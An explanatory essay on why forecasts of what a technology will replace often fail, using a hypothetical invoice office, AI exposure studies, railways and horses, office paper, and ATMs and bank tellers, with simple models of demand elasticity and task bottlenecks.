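# Why forecasts of what a new technology will replace so often miss

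## What a forecast of substitution claims

A substitution forecast is a prediction that a technology will take over a named activity, tool or job, such as that the car will replace the horse or that software will replace the doctors who read X-rays. People have made and feared such forecasts since the first factories. *Time* magazine warned in February 1961 that "automation is beginning to move in and eliminate office jobs too", and three years later President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on the question. It concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, by the economist David Autor (2015), compares these fears with what happened. Farming employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, mostly because of machinery, yet the share of the population in paid work rose over the same century. Work in general did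 not disappear, but some kinds of work nearly did. The forecasts worth examining are therefore those that name what will be replaced.

### An office with three tasks

Economists who study automation start from the task, one unit of work with its own result, such as counting out cash or reading a scan. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) give the example of a shirt, which involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving the cloth, dyeing it, keeping the accounts and making the sale. Either a person or a machine can do each of these tasks. A task differs from a skill, which Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, defines as the worker's expertise in performing tasks. A pocket calculator does the task of adding up without having a bookkeeper's skill. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do.

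An imaginary wholesaler's office handles 1,200 paper invoices a week from suppliers. Keying the figures into the ledger takes six minutes an invoice, or 120 hours a week. Matching each invoice with the original order takes three minutes, or 60 hours a week. One invoice in ten disagrees with its order, and a clerk has to ring the supplier. These queries take half an hour each, or another 60 hours a week. The total is 240 hours, or six people working 40 hours each. On the staff chart, three data clerks do the keying and three account clerks share the matching and the queries.

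A software firm now offers the wholesaler a program that reads scanned invoices. The program is a substitute for the clerk in keying, because it can do that task instead. It may be a complement to the clerk's work on queries, meaning that this work becomes more valuable when the technology gets cheaper or better. If entering an invoice costs almost nothing, the wholesaler can afford to deal with many more small suppliers, and somebody has to sort out their mistakes by telephone. The same machine can also substitute for one worker and complement another. In Autor's example, an excavator lowers the wages of a labourer who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive the excavator.

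Displacement is a fall in an activity, or in the number of people doing it, that the technology caused. If the wholesaler loses its biggest customer and only 600 invoices arrive each week, keying falls to 60 hours, but no technology has displaced anybody. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the word more narrowly, for machines taking over tasks that people used to do. They weigh it against a productivity effect, in which cheaper production raises the demand for the tasks that people still perform. In the simplest version of their model, labour's share of the value produced equals the share of tasks left to people. If people did every task and machines then take over half, labour's share falls from all of the value to half, and the total wage bill holds steady only if the value produced doubles. It may or may not grow that much, so a forecaster can be right about displacement in a task and still know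 little about total employment or pay.

### Four claims and four misses

A saleswoman tells a wholesaler that within two years the program she sells will do the keying and the three data clerks can go. She is making four claims: which activity will shrink (keying), whose work it is (the data clerks'), how the change will happen (the program will do the task), and when (within two years).

The part of a forecast that forecasters most easily leave unstated is the route by which workers will lose the work. A machine can do a task in the worker's place, as a computer does when it processes a payroll. Or the task can stop being necessary, as when cars left blacksmiths with few horses to shoe. Autor gives both examples. The worker loses the work in both cases, but someone watching for the change would have had to look in different places.

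Each of the four claims can fail independently. The table shows the office's weekly hours at the end of year two, first as the saleswoman expects them and then for four different ways her forecast could miss. In every row, the program reads invoices as well as she promised.

| | Keying | Matching | Queries | Who loses hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 120 | 60 | 60 | |
| As forecast | 0 | 60 | 60 | The three data clerks |
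| Wrong activity | 100 | 0 | 60 | Mainly the account clerks |
| Wrong people | 0 | 60 | 60 | All six, half a week each |
| Wrong route | 0 | 0 | 12 | The data clerks and most of the account clerks |
| Wrong date | 120 | 60 | 60 | Nobody until year seven |

A forecast can name the wrong activity. The finance director, who signs the accounts, insists that a clerk check every figure on the screen before it enters the ledger. Checking takes five minutes where typing took six, so the keying stage still needs 100 hours. But the clerks had typed only the totals, while the program captures every line, so the ordering system can now compare invoices with orders without help. The saleswoman's forecast named keying, but the work that disappears is the next stage, matching.

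In this case, the forecast is right about the hours lost but wrong about who loses them. The staff chart is years out of date. Because nobody likes typing for 40 hours a week, the six clerks had long ago begun to share all the work, and each spent 20 hours a week on keying. The office loses 120 hours of work a week, as forecast, but no three clerks did only keying, so the wholesaler cuts all six to half time. The account clerks, who thought their jobs were safe, lose as many hours as the data clerks.

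A forecast can be wrong about the route by which a technology replaces work. The program has a second feature, which lets a supplier turn the wholesaler's order straight into an electronic invoice. Within two years every supplier uses it. No paper arrives, nobody keys anything, and the data clerks leave on the predicted date, although the program has not had to read their invoices. This is still a miss, because the route matters to the account clerks. An invoice made from the order hardly ever disagrees with it, so matching goes too, and only 24 of the 120 weekly queries remain, most of them about short deliveries. The account clerks' work falls from 120 hours to 12. Anyone who judged the clerks' prospects by how well the program could read would have overlooked the feature that removed the work.

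*Wrong date.* The old ledger cannot accept the program's output, and the wholesaler does not replace it until year seven. Then everything happens as the saleswoman described, but five years late. Those five years include about 31,000 hours of keying that were forecast to disappear, and a data clerk who quit in year two because of the forecast gave up five years' wages. A change can also come earlier than forecast, and a worker who expects ten years and gets two is worse off still. A forecast with no date can hardly be proved wrong, because the forecaster can always reply "not yet". This is one reason old forecasts are hard to score.

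### Whether the machine works is a separate question

The saleswoman was right about the program in all four cases. She could have proved in a demonstration that it read 99 out of 100 invoices correctly, but the wholesaler would still have learned nothing about the finance director, the staff chart, the suppliers' habits or the ledger.

In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg complained that writers on innovation had fixed on the question "Will it work?" and neglected subtler uncertainties. He was more interested in how badly people foresee the effects of an invention after its makers have shown that it works. His cases include both kinds of mistake. One about whether a machine would work dates from 1940, when a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine impractical for aircraft because it would have to weigh 15 pounds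 per horsepower, against slightly over one pound for existing engines. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, accepted that the laser worked but misjudged its uses. They were at first unwilling to patent it because light waves had never mattered to communications. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, installed in 1988, carried 40,000. In fairness to the lawyers, the laser was of little use to telephones until good optical fibre was available, so they would have had to foresee the fibre too.

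Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal, and he chose inventions that turned out to matter a great deal. His cases show that people can be right about the machine and wrong about its effects, but they cannot show how often this happens.

### Exposure and the lists behind it

Many forecasts about AI and work start from exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or that people are observed using it for. Exposure does not measure job loss. The most cited figures come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led by researchers at OpenAI. It counted a task as exposed if a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs for it with no loss of quality. On that definition, about 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about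 19 per cent had at least half.

The invoice office shows how much an exposure score depends on the counting rules. If the program cuts keying from six minutes to three, keying is exposed, though it still occupies clerks for 60 hours a week. If the program saves only two and a half minutes, keying is not exposed, though the wholesaler saves 50 hours. Eloundou and colleagues also publish three versions of the score. The lowest counts only tasks that a chatbot can speed up unaided, the highest adds those that need extra software, and the middle one gives these added tasks half weight. Reading scanned paper needs extra software, so an office with one such task in three scores 0, 17 or 33 per cent, even if that task fills half of everyone's paid time. For real workers, the human raters' estimate of how many have at least half their tasks exposed runs from 3 per cent on the lowest version to 49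 per cent on the highest.

An exposure score bears on only one of the four claims in a substitution forecast, the one about the activity, and only partly on that. Eloundou and colleagues state that they do not separate helping a worker from displacing one, and that they predict no timeline. Later users have been less careful. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) trace the 2023 figures into policy studies that ask which workers will be harmed, and insist that the scores are "signals, not forecasts". They also describe a replication in which three newer AI models applied the same scoring rules. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and their scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental with physical work.

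Any such score needs a list of tasks, and most researchers take theirs from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor with detailed data on 923 occupations. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used it. The database's *Task Statements* file has 18,796 entries, each tied to one occupation. One entry for survey researchers is "consult with clients to identify survey needs and specific requirements". People who hold the job, or experts on it, rate each statement, and a task counts as core if it reaches 67 per cent on relevance and an average of 3.0 on importance. Respondents can also suggest missing tasks, which reviewers consider adding.

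This procedure identifies the duties that most people in an occupation recognise as theirs. It does much less well with what people do for one another, or do because they happen to be present. Putka and colleagues note that O\*NET does not list what psychologists call contextual performance, such as helping colleagues or volunteering to mentor a new recruit. They expect AI to affect this side of work far less than it affects listed tasks, and so suspect that existing studies overstate how much of a job AI can automate. They give reasons for this expectation but have not tested it. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their own analysis "would largely be invalidated" if occupations do not really break down into tasks.

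The three listed tasks account for all 240 paid hours in the invoice office, but the list omits two other things the data clerks do. They teach each new account clerk which suppliers habitually overcharge, and they catch some duplicate invoices, since a person who types 400 invoices a week tends to notice when the same one comes in twice. A forecaster who works from the list will put the cost of losing these duties at zero.

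## New technologies judged by the thing they resemble

A new machine's uses aren't known in advance, so people usually predict what it will replace by looking at the tasks of an older one. Rosenberg sees this habit behind many of the failed forecasts he collected. He writes that people repeatedly took a new technology for "a mere supplement that would offset certain inherent limitations" of the one they already had. They assumed it would do what the telegraph or the canal did badly.

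Alexander Graham Bell thought of the telephone as a kind of telegraph. His 1876 telephone patent is titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". Western Union, the American telegraph company, declined to buy the patent for $100,000, and by 1879 was willing to leave the telephone business if Bell promised to keep out of telegraphs. People at first expected businessmen to use the telephone much as they used the telegraph, to exchange exact messages such as the terms of a contract.

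Guglielmo Marconi, who invented the radio, expected it to serve places that no wire could reach, such as ships at sea. He expected his customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies, each sending private messages to one chosen receiver. In 1915 J. J. Carty, the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, forecast that wireless telephones would mainly extend the wire network. A man who later became a leader of the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for public broadcasts, the Sunday sermon, because only preachers regularly addressed a mass public. The first regular broadcasts came 24 years after Marconi's two-mile message of 1896, by the dates in Maclaurin's *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry* (1949). Even a complete list of the telegraph's failings would not have included its inability to play music in people's homes.

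### Why the resemblance misleads

Rosenberg's explanations mostly excuse the people who made these mistakes. New technologies usually start out crude, and early observers judge what they can see. In 1949 most informed people expected computers to do fast calculations for a few scientific and data-processing users, and thought a handful of machines would meet world demand. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. Rosenberg thinks he was "not necessarily far off the mark" about the computers of the time. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, filled a room more than 100 feet long and ran on 18,000 vacuum tubes, which all had to work at once. Watson failed to foresee how small, cheap and reliable later computers would become. Howard Aiken, a Harvard physicist and computer pioneer, had less excuse. As late as 1956 he said that if a machine for solving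 differential equations also turned out to suit a department store's billing, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". Stores were soon billing their customers by computer.

An invention may also be of little use until another one is made. The laser was of little use to telephone companies until they had good optical fibre, and the fibre of the early 1960s was too crude to carry calls. Rosenberg mentions an excellent 1981 book on the telecommunications industry that did not discuss fibre. The Bell Labs lawyers who saw no use for the laser would have had to be about twenty years ahead of the specialists to foresee its use in telephony. Computers depended on the transistor in the same way. When Bell Labs announced the transistor in 1948, *The New York Times* gave it a small item in its radio column and suggested that it might improve hearing aids.

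People find it even harder to imagine a whole system that nobody has built. A factory owner of the 1890s could easily see an electric motor as a replacement for the steam engine. But much of the gain came from rearranging the factory, because electric power let owners place machines much more freely. Owners took decades to learn how to do this well, and those with sound old buildings were in no hurry to scrap them. Dynamos date from the early 1880s, but only a quarter of American factories used electric power in 1910, and three-quarters did in 1930. The benefit did not show up in measured productivity until the 1920s.

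The biggest use of an invention may also lie in an industry its makers never considered. Eighteenth-century engineers built the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. Improved versions then drove textile mills and ironworks, and in the United States before the Civil War the engine's main use was in transport. American firms likewise first thought of the video recorder as equipment for television stations. RCA and Ampex gave up long before they had a usable product, and Matsushita and Sony later sold recorders to households.

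### What railways did to canals, coaches and horses

Railways are Rosenberg's main example of people mistaking a new system for an addition to an old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, he writes, people thought of railways as feeders to the canals, useful where the ground did not suit a canal. His source is a history of American railways. In Britain the feeder idea was a fair description for a time. According to the essay *The Rail Revolution* (2022), rails served only as minor branches until they seriously challenged canals as main routes, about twenty years after the engineer Richard Trevithick gave up on the steam locomotive. The canals began to decline in the 1840s, and railway companies eventually took control of about a third of the canal mileage, according to Tring Local History Museum.

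By that time British politicians and investors had swung to a different error. Andrew Odlyzko's *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual* (2016) shows that almost all of them believed railways existed to join big cities, by lines as straight as possible. Sir Robert Peel, prime minister at the height of the railway boom, praised one such line in 1847 by comparing it with the road a Roman general had chosen through the same country. The promoters of the Manchester and Leeds Railway told Parliament in 1836 to expect passenger journeys averaging 31.1 miles, but in the first half of 1843 the average was 14.4. Most passengers were making local trips, and by the early 1850s many observers regarded the direct lines, which bypassed the towns in between, as costly mistakes.

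The same generation expected the railway to replace the horse. Supporters and opponents of railways agreed about this, Odlyzko writes in a short essay, *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*. They were right about the main roads. In early 1830, 29 coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester. A year later there were four, and two years after that there was one. Doncaster, a staging post on a trunk road, had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845. These figures come from *A horse-drawn society?* (2008), a historical essay that draws on the work of F. M. L. Thompson. The table compares its national counts of horses working on British roads with the railway statistics in UMass Dartmouth's *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900* (2018).

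| | 1850 or 1851 | 1900 or 1901 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail passengers | 72.9 million | 1,114.6 million | 15 times |
| Rail freight, tons | 38 million | 420 million | 11 times |
| Horses in commercial passenger transport | 103,000 | 464,000 | 4.5 times |
| Horses pulling freight vehicles | 161,000 | 702,000 | 4.4 times |

The population was growing by about 1.5 per cent a year in the 1840s, a rate at which it would have taken half a century to double. Horses multiplied faster because trains could not deliver to the door. "Without carriages and carts the railways would have been like stranded whales", Thompson wrote. Until the motor age, horses had to fetch the extra goods and passengers from the station. Railway companies were also large buyers. The London and South Western paid £44 10s for a horse in 1867 and £54 17s for the same type in 1872. British railways owned 27,826 horses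 in 1913, according to Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse*. The railway replaced horses on long hauls but increased demand for them on the short hauls at either end. Thompson also gives some of the credit to the growth of towns, with their omnibuses and cabs, so the table does not show how many of the extra horses were due to the railways.

One leading coach owner described what the railways were doing as "annihilation." Another, named Sherman, forecast in April 1839 that there would be as much work for horses as ever, even after the railways had driven most coaches off the long routes, because an extraordinary number of omnibuses and cabs were already appearing in the streets.

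Few others reasoned that way, probably because they took the amount of traffic as fixed. If it is, each train passenger is one fewer for the coaches, and horses must lose work. Odlyzko has found no railway prospectus from before 1850 that promised continued growth. In the autumn of 1849 *The Times* predicted that the country's traffic would nearly double by 1875. Robert Lucas Nash, a pioneering financial analyst, dismissed the estimate as "visionary", but railway revenue had doubled by 1857.

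### Paper in the computerised office

The 1975 *Business Week* article "The Office of the Future" contains the best-known forecast of a paperless office. Its experts foresaw a networked personal computer on every desk when such computers barely existed. They also thought bosses' fondness for dictating letters to stenographers would be a major obstacle to giving up paper, according to the Georgia newspaper Connect Savannah.

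When computers arrived in offices, they were for a time a complement to paper, and offices used more of it. Consumption of common office paper rose by 14.7 per cent between 1995 and 2000, and organisations that began to use e-mail increased their paper consumption by 40 per cent. Both figures come from *The Myth of the Paperless Office*, a 2002 book by Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper, as cited by the blog Conversable Economist (2012).

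A paper document stores information, carries it from one person to another, and gives the reader something to hold and write on. Computers were good at storing and carrying documents long before they offered a comfortable way to read them, and because they made documents easier to write and send, people had more to print. Sellen and Harper attributed paper's survival to how easily people can grasp, fold, carry and mark it. According to CMSWire, they predicted that paper would continue to predominate in tasks such as browsing and reading to make sense of information.

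Their book came out just as the figures were turning. No single count covers the whole period, and the ones that exist measure different things. American demand for uncoated free sheet, the grade that includes copy paper, fell by 10 per cent in the three years after 1999, as the trade publisher RISI reported in *Uncoated free-sheet mills react to challenging 10% drop in demand*. The sharp losses were in products such as pre-printed forms and carbonless copy sheets, while demand for the main business papers slipped by 1 per cent in 2001 and grew by about 2 per cent in 2002. Americans bought only 1.6 per cent less printing and writing paper in 2006 than in 2000, by the figures in Recycling Today. By about the middle of the decade, offices were keeping records on networks instead of in cabinets, and filing was vanishing from secretaries' job descriptions, as The Christian Science Monitor noted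 in *What ever happened to the paperless office?*

North Americans' use of paper of all kinds then fell steeply, from 652 pounds per head in 2005 to 504 pounds in 2009. The industry report that Conversable Economist quotes attributes the fall mainly to the financial crisis, which drove companies to look hard at what they were printing, and predicted that the new habits would outlast the recession. They seem to have lasted. World demand for printing and writing paper has declined steadily since 2008, and it fell by 2.6 per cent in 2015, according to an article in Longreads (2018). The article attributes the decline partly to tablets, e-readers and smartphones, which readers can hold and carry, unlike desktop computers. Sellen and Harper may have been right about why people liked paper but wrong to suppose that only paper could offer those qualities.

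The decline began about thirty years after *Business Week*'s article, and a paper maker who closed mills in 1975 would have missed a quarter of a century of rising sales. It has affected only certain kinds of paper. World output of all paper was still growing in 2014, when it reached 400 million tonnes (Conversable Economist, 2019).

### Better sailing ships and rivals from elsewhere

People usually compare a new machine with the old one as it is now, though the old one's makers may be about to improve it. Rosenberg points out that some of the greatest advances in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, just after shipbuilders had introduced the iron steamship and the engines that would displace sail around the start of the twentieth century. New hulls made sailing ships faster and roomier, and labour-saving machinery cut their crews by two-thirds. Gas lamps for indoor lighting also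 improved most shortly after the electric light bulb appeared. Rosenberg suggests that competition spurred the makers on, but concedes that the timing may be coincidence.

The telephone network is better evidence for his argument, because there he can connect improvements in old equipment to delays in adopting new equipment. Engineers found a way to send 24 or more conversations down a pair of wires that had originally carried one, and such improvements frequently led companies to postpone the next generation of equipment. A forecaster who compared a new cable with the old wires as they performed when the cable was launched would have expected the change too soon.

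A new technology may also lose out to one first used in an unrelated field. Communication satellites seemed to have a bright future in the 1970s, but their prospects fell unexpectedly in the 1980s, when telephone companies began to lay optical fibre. Fibre's first significant use had been in the instruments doctors use to look inside the stomach. A forecast that compared satellites only with undersea copper cables would have missed this competitor. In 1996 Rosenberg reported that the medical fibre instruments were themselves losing ground to electronic sensors.

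The motor vehicle, which did not exist in the 1830s, eventually took the work that forecasters of that decade had expected horses to lose to the train. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* puts the peak in British horse numbers at 1905, though the number pulling freight was still rising in 1911, when it stood at 832,000. A horse census that the Ashburton Guardian reported in *Fewer Horses* (1935) counted 1,875,215 animals in Britain in 1924 and 1,246,048 ten years later, with a fall of 60 per cent among van horses. The forecast was some seventy years early, though a coachman who stayed in the trade after 1835 would have had to move from the turnpike to a city cab.

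### Selected cases and reasonable errors

Luc Soete, an economist who commented on Rosenberg's paper, asked whether historians study such technologies because their effects were surprising. If so, the cases are weak evidence about technologies in general. The railway and office paper examples have the same weakness, since writers retell them because the forecasts failed. Soete also doubted that all research is equally unpredictable. A company designing its next computer chip follows a fairly straight path towards smaller parts, while a company looking for a drug relies largely on trial and error.

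The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought that people had imagined plenty, but the wrong things. In the mid-twentieth century, many expected space travel to be common by the 1990s. That error could not have come from treating the rocket as a modest improvement on something older, so resemblance does not explain every failed forecast.

Some of the errors were more reasonable than others. Some histories still mock Dionysius Lardner, a popular science writer, for doubting in the 1830s that steamships could profitably cross the Atlantic. Odlyzko finds that Lardner appears to have relied on old statistics for the efficiency of steam engines and treated them as true of the best engines of 1838. Up-to-date figures would have corrected him, but no measurement of ENIAC would have let Watson foresee the microprocessor.

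Some forecasts were good. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calls the accuracy of railway promoters' demand estimates in the 1830s "astounding" and contrasts it with the delusions of the following decade. But the Manchester and Leeds plan, also from the 1830s, assumed that passengers would travel twice as far as they actually did.

The fact-checking site Snopes established that a much-quoted 1829 letter from Martin Van Buren, a future president, to President Andrew Jackson is a fake. In it, Van Buren begs Jackson to protect the canals from the railways and warns, among other things, that farmers who grow hay for the boats' horses will be ruined. Those farmers would have had little to fear. American census-takers counted 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 27.5 million in 1910, according to The Victorian Web.

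## Why automating a task need not end a job

British horses kept their work through the railway age partly because trains brought more goods and passengers to the stations than they took off the roads. Economists tell a similar story about American bank tellers and the cash machine (ATM), and optimists about automation often repeat it. *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (David Oks, 2026) begins with an interview in which Vice President J. D. Vance said that technology "more often facilitates human productivity as opposed to replacing human workers". President Obama had drawn the opposite lesson in June 2011, when he cited the cash machine as an example of how businesses were managing with fewer people (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2015).

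Each view fits a different period. Teller numbers held up during about thirty years of cash machine use, then fell steeply after 2010. Obama spoke just as the decline was beginning, though cash machines were probably not the main cause of the decline.

### A machine to replace the teller

Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine at a branch on Long Island in 1969. Don Wetzel, the chief planner at Docutel, a company that developed early machines, recalled in 1995 that he had told colleagues they could build one to perform at least 90 per cent of a teller's transactions, according to Invention & Technology's *Dollars Ex Machina*. In the 1970s the New York Daily News wrote that the white-shirted teller seemed "a vestige of a past era". The software company MX (2020) cites a 1973 article in *The New York Times* as forecasting that machines would replace up to 75 per cent of tellers.

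Wetzel forecast what a machine could do, while the newspaper forecast how many people would lose their jobs. A bank whose machines handle nine in ten transactions will still need more than a tenth of its former tellers if customers make more transactions than before or the bank opens new branches.

For years ATMs did not threaten tellers' jobs. At one point in 1971 the United States had 40 of them, and none was working. The number reached about 100,000 in the 1990s and 400,000 by 2010. By the 1990s a transaction cost much less at a machine than with a teller. A chart on the Senate Banking Committee's *ATM's Cut Bank Transaction Costs* page, with 1996 figures from Gemini Consulting, puts the average at $1.07 with a teller and 27 cents at a machine. The Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology* repeats a *Wall Street Journal* estimate of 90 cents to $2 for the teller and 40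 cents for the machine. Neither estimate applies to the 1970s, when banks had to pay for unreliable machines as well as a full staff of tellers. Banks also did not keep the whole saving. The Boston Fed notes that customers who got used to cash machines began to demand more convenience and better products, which also cost money.

Meanwhile, the number of bank tellers rose modestly, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010 by Autor's count, though they became a smaller share of all workers. The University of Michigan's Ford School gives a larger rise, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, but most of that growth came in the 1970s, before cash machines had spread far. Metro US's *Why Bank Tellers Won’t Become Extinct Any Time Soon* reports 531,000 tellers in 1980, after a decade in which only computer operators and specialists had multiplied faster. Cash machines can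 hardly have caused that growth, and teller numbers held fairly steady over the next thirty years.

### Fewer tellers in more branches

*Toil and Technology* (2015), by the economist James Bessen, gives the standard explanation of why cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Because branches now cost less to run, banks opened more of them to gain market share, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent.

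Tellers per urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, but the number of urban branches grew by 43 per cent, which nearly made up for the loss. Since 13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93, urban branches employed about 7 per cent fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988. Allowing for rounding in the figures 20 and 13, the fall could be anywhere from 1 to 13 per cent. Banks would have needed 54 per cent more urban branches to keep the number of tellers unchanged.

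The national total held up partly because it covers places and years that Bessen's averages leave out. According to *Employed full time*, an official series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's data site, the number of full-time tellers rose from 301,000 in 2004 to 332,000 in 2010. That is an increase of about a tenth in the six years after Bessen's branch figures end.

Looser banking rules and the growth of sales work also mattered, but Bessen's two numbers already include their effects. Many states relaxed their limits on opening branches in the 1980s and 1990s, as Conversable Economist points out, so some of the 43 per cent growth in branches would have happened without the machines. Sales work helps to explain why an urban branch kept as many as 13 tellers. Once machines were handing out the cash, banks wanted tellers to get to know customers and interest them in credit cards,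 loans and investments, which Bessen and Autor call relationship banking.

Another federal reform encouraged banks to install cash machines. In *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, written for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Morisi (1996) traced the industry's upheaval to 1980, when Congress began to lift the ceiling on the interest banks could pay. Banks then had to compete for depositors, and cash machines were one way to attract them while cutting costs. Morisi described an industry managing growing assets with fewer workers, and thought cash machines might have contributed to the job losses, along with bank failures and mergers. A reader in 1996 could reasonably have concluded that the 1973 forecast was coming true.

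Bessen's averages also don't show how much of the fall in tellers per branch came from the machines and how much from spreading customers across more branches. Suppose a city's banks had opened 43 per cent more branches without installing any machines, and customers had made the same number of visits as before. Each branch would have had fewer customers and needed 14 tellers instead of 20, which is close to what happened. Bessen's order of events is still plausible, because machines certainly took over a great many withdrawals.

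### How much demand has to grow

In general, the labour an activity needs equals its output multiplied by the labour per unit of output. In the teller example, output is the number of branches and labour per unit is the number of tellers per branch. Automation cuts the labour per unit, so total hours of work fall unless output grows enough to make up for it.

How much output grows depends largely on price. Suppose a machine removes a share *a* of the labour in each unit, and labour makes up a share *s* of the unit's cost. The cost then falls by *s* times *a*. If the machine removes 35 per cent of the labour and labour is half the cost, the unit becomes 17.5 per cent cheaper. Suppose also that competition forces sellers to pass on the whole saving. Buyers respond according to the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per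 cent. Output grows by the factor (1 − *sa*)^(−*e*), and labour changes by the factor

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *sa*)^(−*e*)

With an elasticity of 1, the 17.5 per cent price cut raises sales by 21 per cent. Labour falls to 0.65 × 1.21, or 79 per cent of what it was. For labour to grow, sales must rise by more than 54 per cent, which requires an elasticity above about 2.2. The table shows how many of every 100 workers remain when labour is half the cost.

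| Labour removed from each unit | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 3 | Elasticity needed to keep all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 79 | 96 | 116 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 46 | 71 | 109 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 10 | 18 | 35 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | None is enough |

The bottom row shows a fully automated firm, where higher sales cannot bring back jobs because the work no longer needs labour. The other rows depend heavily on labour's share of the cost. With the same 35 per cent cut, an elasticity of 1 is enough to keep everyone employed if labour is the whole cost, but the elasticity has to reach 4.7 if labour is only a quarter of it. Labour-intensive work is therefore not necessarily the most at risk, because when wages are most of the cost, a machine that saves labour also cuts the price sharply, which gives demand the best chance of growing enough to preserve the jobs.

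The formula is too favourable to automation in some ways. It leaves out the cost of buying and running the machine, which reduces the saving. It also assumes that sellers pass the whole saving on to customers. If they keep half of it as profit, the break-even elasticity in the 35 per cent case rises from 2.2 to 4.7. The formula also applies to all sellers together. One firm that cuts its price can grow very quickly by taking customers from its rivals, but the rivals' workers then lose the hours that its own workers gain.

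The bank itself is the buyer of branches, and it decides how many to open at the new, lower cost. If tellers had made up half the cost of a branch, the 43 per cent growth in branches would imply an elasticity of about 1.9, slightly below the break-even level at which teller jobs hold steady. The true response to lower costs was probably weaker, because banks had also gained new legal freedom to open branches.

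### Cloth, from one set of clothes to full closets

Bessen compares the tellers to weavers. Over the nineteenth century, power looms eliminated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew. With 2 per cent of the labour left in each yard, factories had to produce fifty times as much cloth to employ the same number of weavers, and their output grew by more than that. Some of the increase replaced weaving done in households, since people had made much of their cloth at home on the farm. A count of factory jobs leaves out the home weaving that disappeared, so it overstates the growth in weaving work as a whole.

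In a later article for the economics site VoxEU, Bessen compares the American cotton, steel and car industries, which all added jobs for decades while automating and then shed them as automation continued. Labour productivity rose at a fairly steady rate throughout, so faster automation can't explain the job losses. Instead, demand had become less responsive to price. In the early nineteenth century the average adult owned one set of clothing, and each fall in the price of cloth allowed people to buy clothes they had long wanted. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets and factories were selling cloth for curtains and upholstery, so further price falls no longer increased sales much.

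Bessen's model of demand borrows an idea that the French engineer Jules Dupuit published in 1844. The possible uses of cloth can be ranked by how much people value them, from the first shirt to the last cushion cover. At a high price, people buy cloth only for the uses they value most. As the price falls, they add less valued uses, of which there are many at first and then fewer and fewer. In such a model, demand is elastic while a good is expensive and becomes inelastic once it is cheap.

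The labour formula then gives a rise in employment followed by a fall, even if the machines improve at a constant pace. Suppose that each of three rounds of automation removes 35 per cent of the labour needed per unit of output, and that labour remains half of total cost. If the elasticity is 3 in the first round, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third, 100 workers become 116, then 91, then 65. A forecaster looking back after the first round would conclude that automation creates jobs, but after the third would conclude that it destroys them.

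Bessen's rule is that the rate of productivity growth determines how fast employment changes, and the elasticity of demand determines whether it rises or falls. The rule is hard to use in advance because economists estimate elasticity from past prices, and Bessen says it shrinks as the price falls. The estimate will therefore tend to be too high when workers most need an accurate one. It may be better to ask how much of the good people would want if it were nearly free.

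Workers in a growing industry can still fare badly. According to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), cotton became one of the largest sectors of the British economy, but weavers' real wages did not rise for decades. Bessen also finds that factory wages stagnated for decades, until technical skills and training became standardised. In his account, weavers' pay rose sharply only in the late nineteenth century, when someone who had started at a power loom as a child might already have been old.

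### The tasks that are left

By then weavers were minding several looms at once, and Bessen thinks their skill in coordinating them had become more valuable as the looms took over the rest of the work. Autor generalizes this. Most work involves several different tasks, and doing the others well is of little use if one goes badly. When machines make most of the steps cheap or reliable, the steps that still need a person limit how much or how well the whole process can produce.

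Automating some steps of a job can make a worker's skill at the remaining steps more valuable. A model by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, illustrates this. Suppose a product takes five steps and is worthless if any of them fails. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, 33 per cent of the products are good. A worker who improves one step to 90 per cent raises that to 37 per cent. If machines perform the other four steps with 99 per cent reliability, the same improvement raises the share of good products from 77 to 86 per cent. The worker's skill has not changed, but it is worth more than twice as much to the employer.

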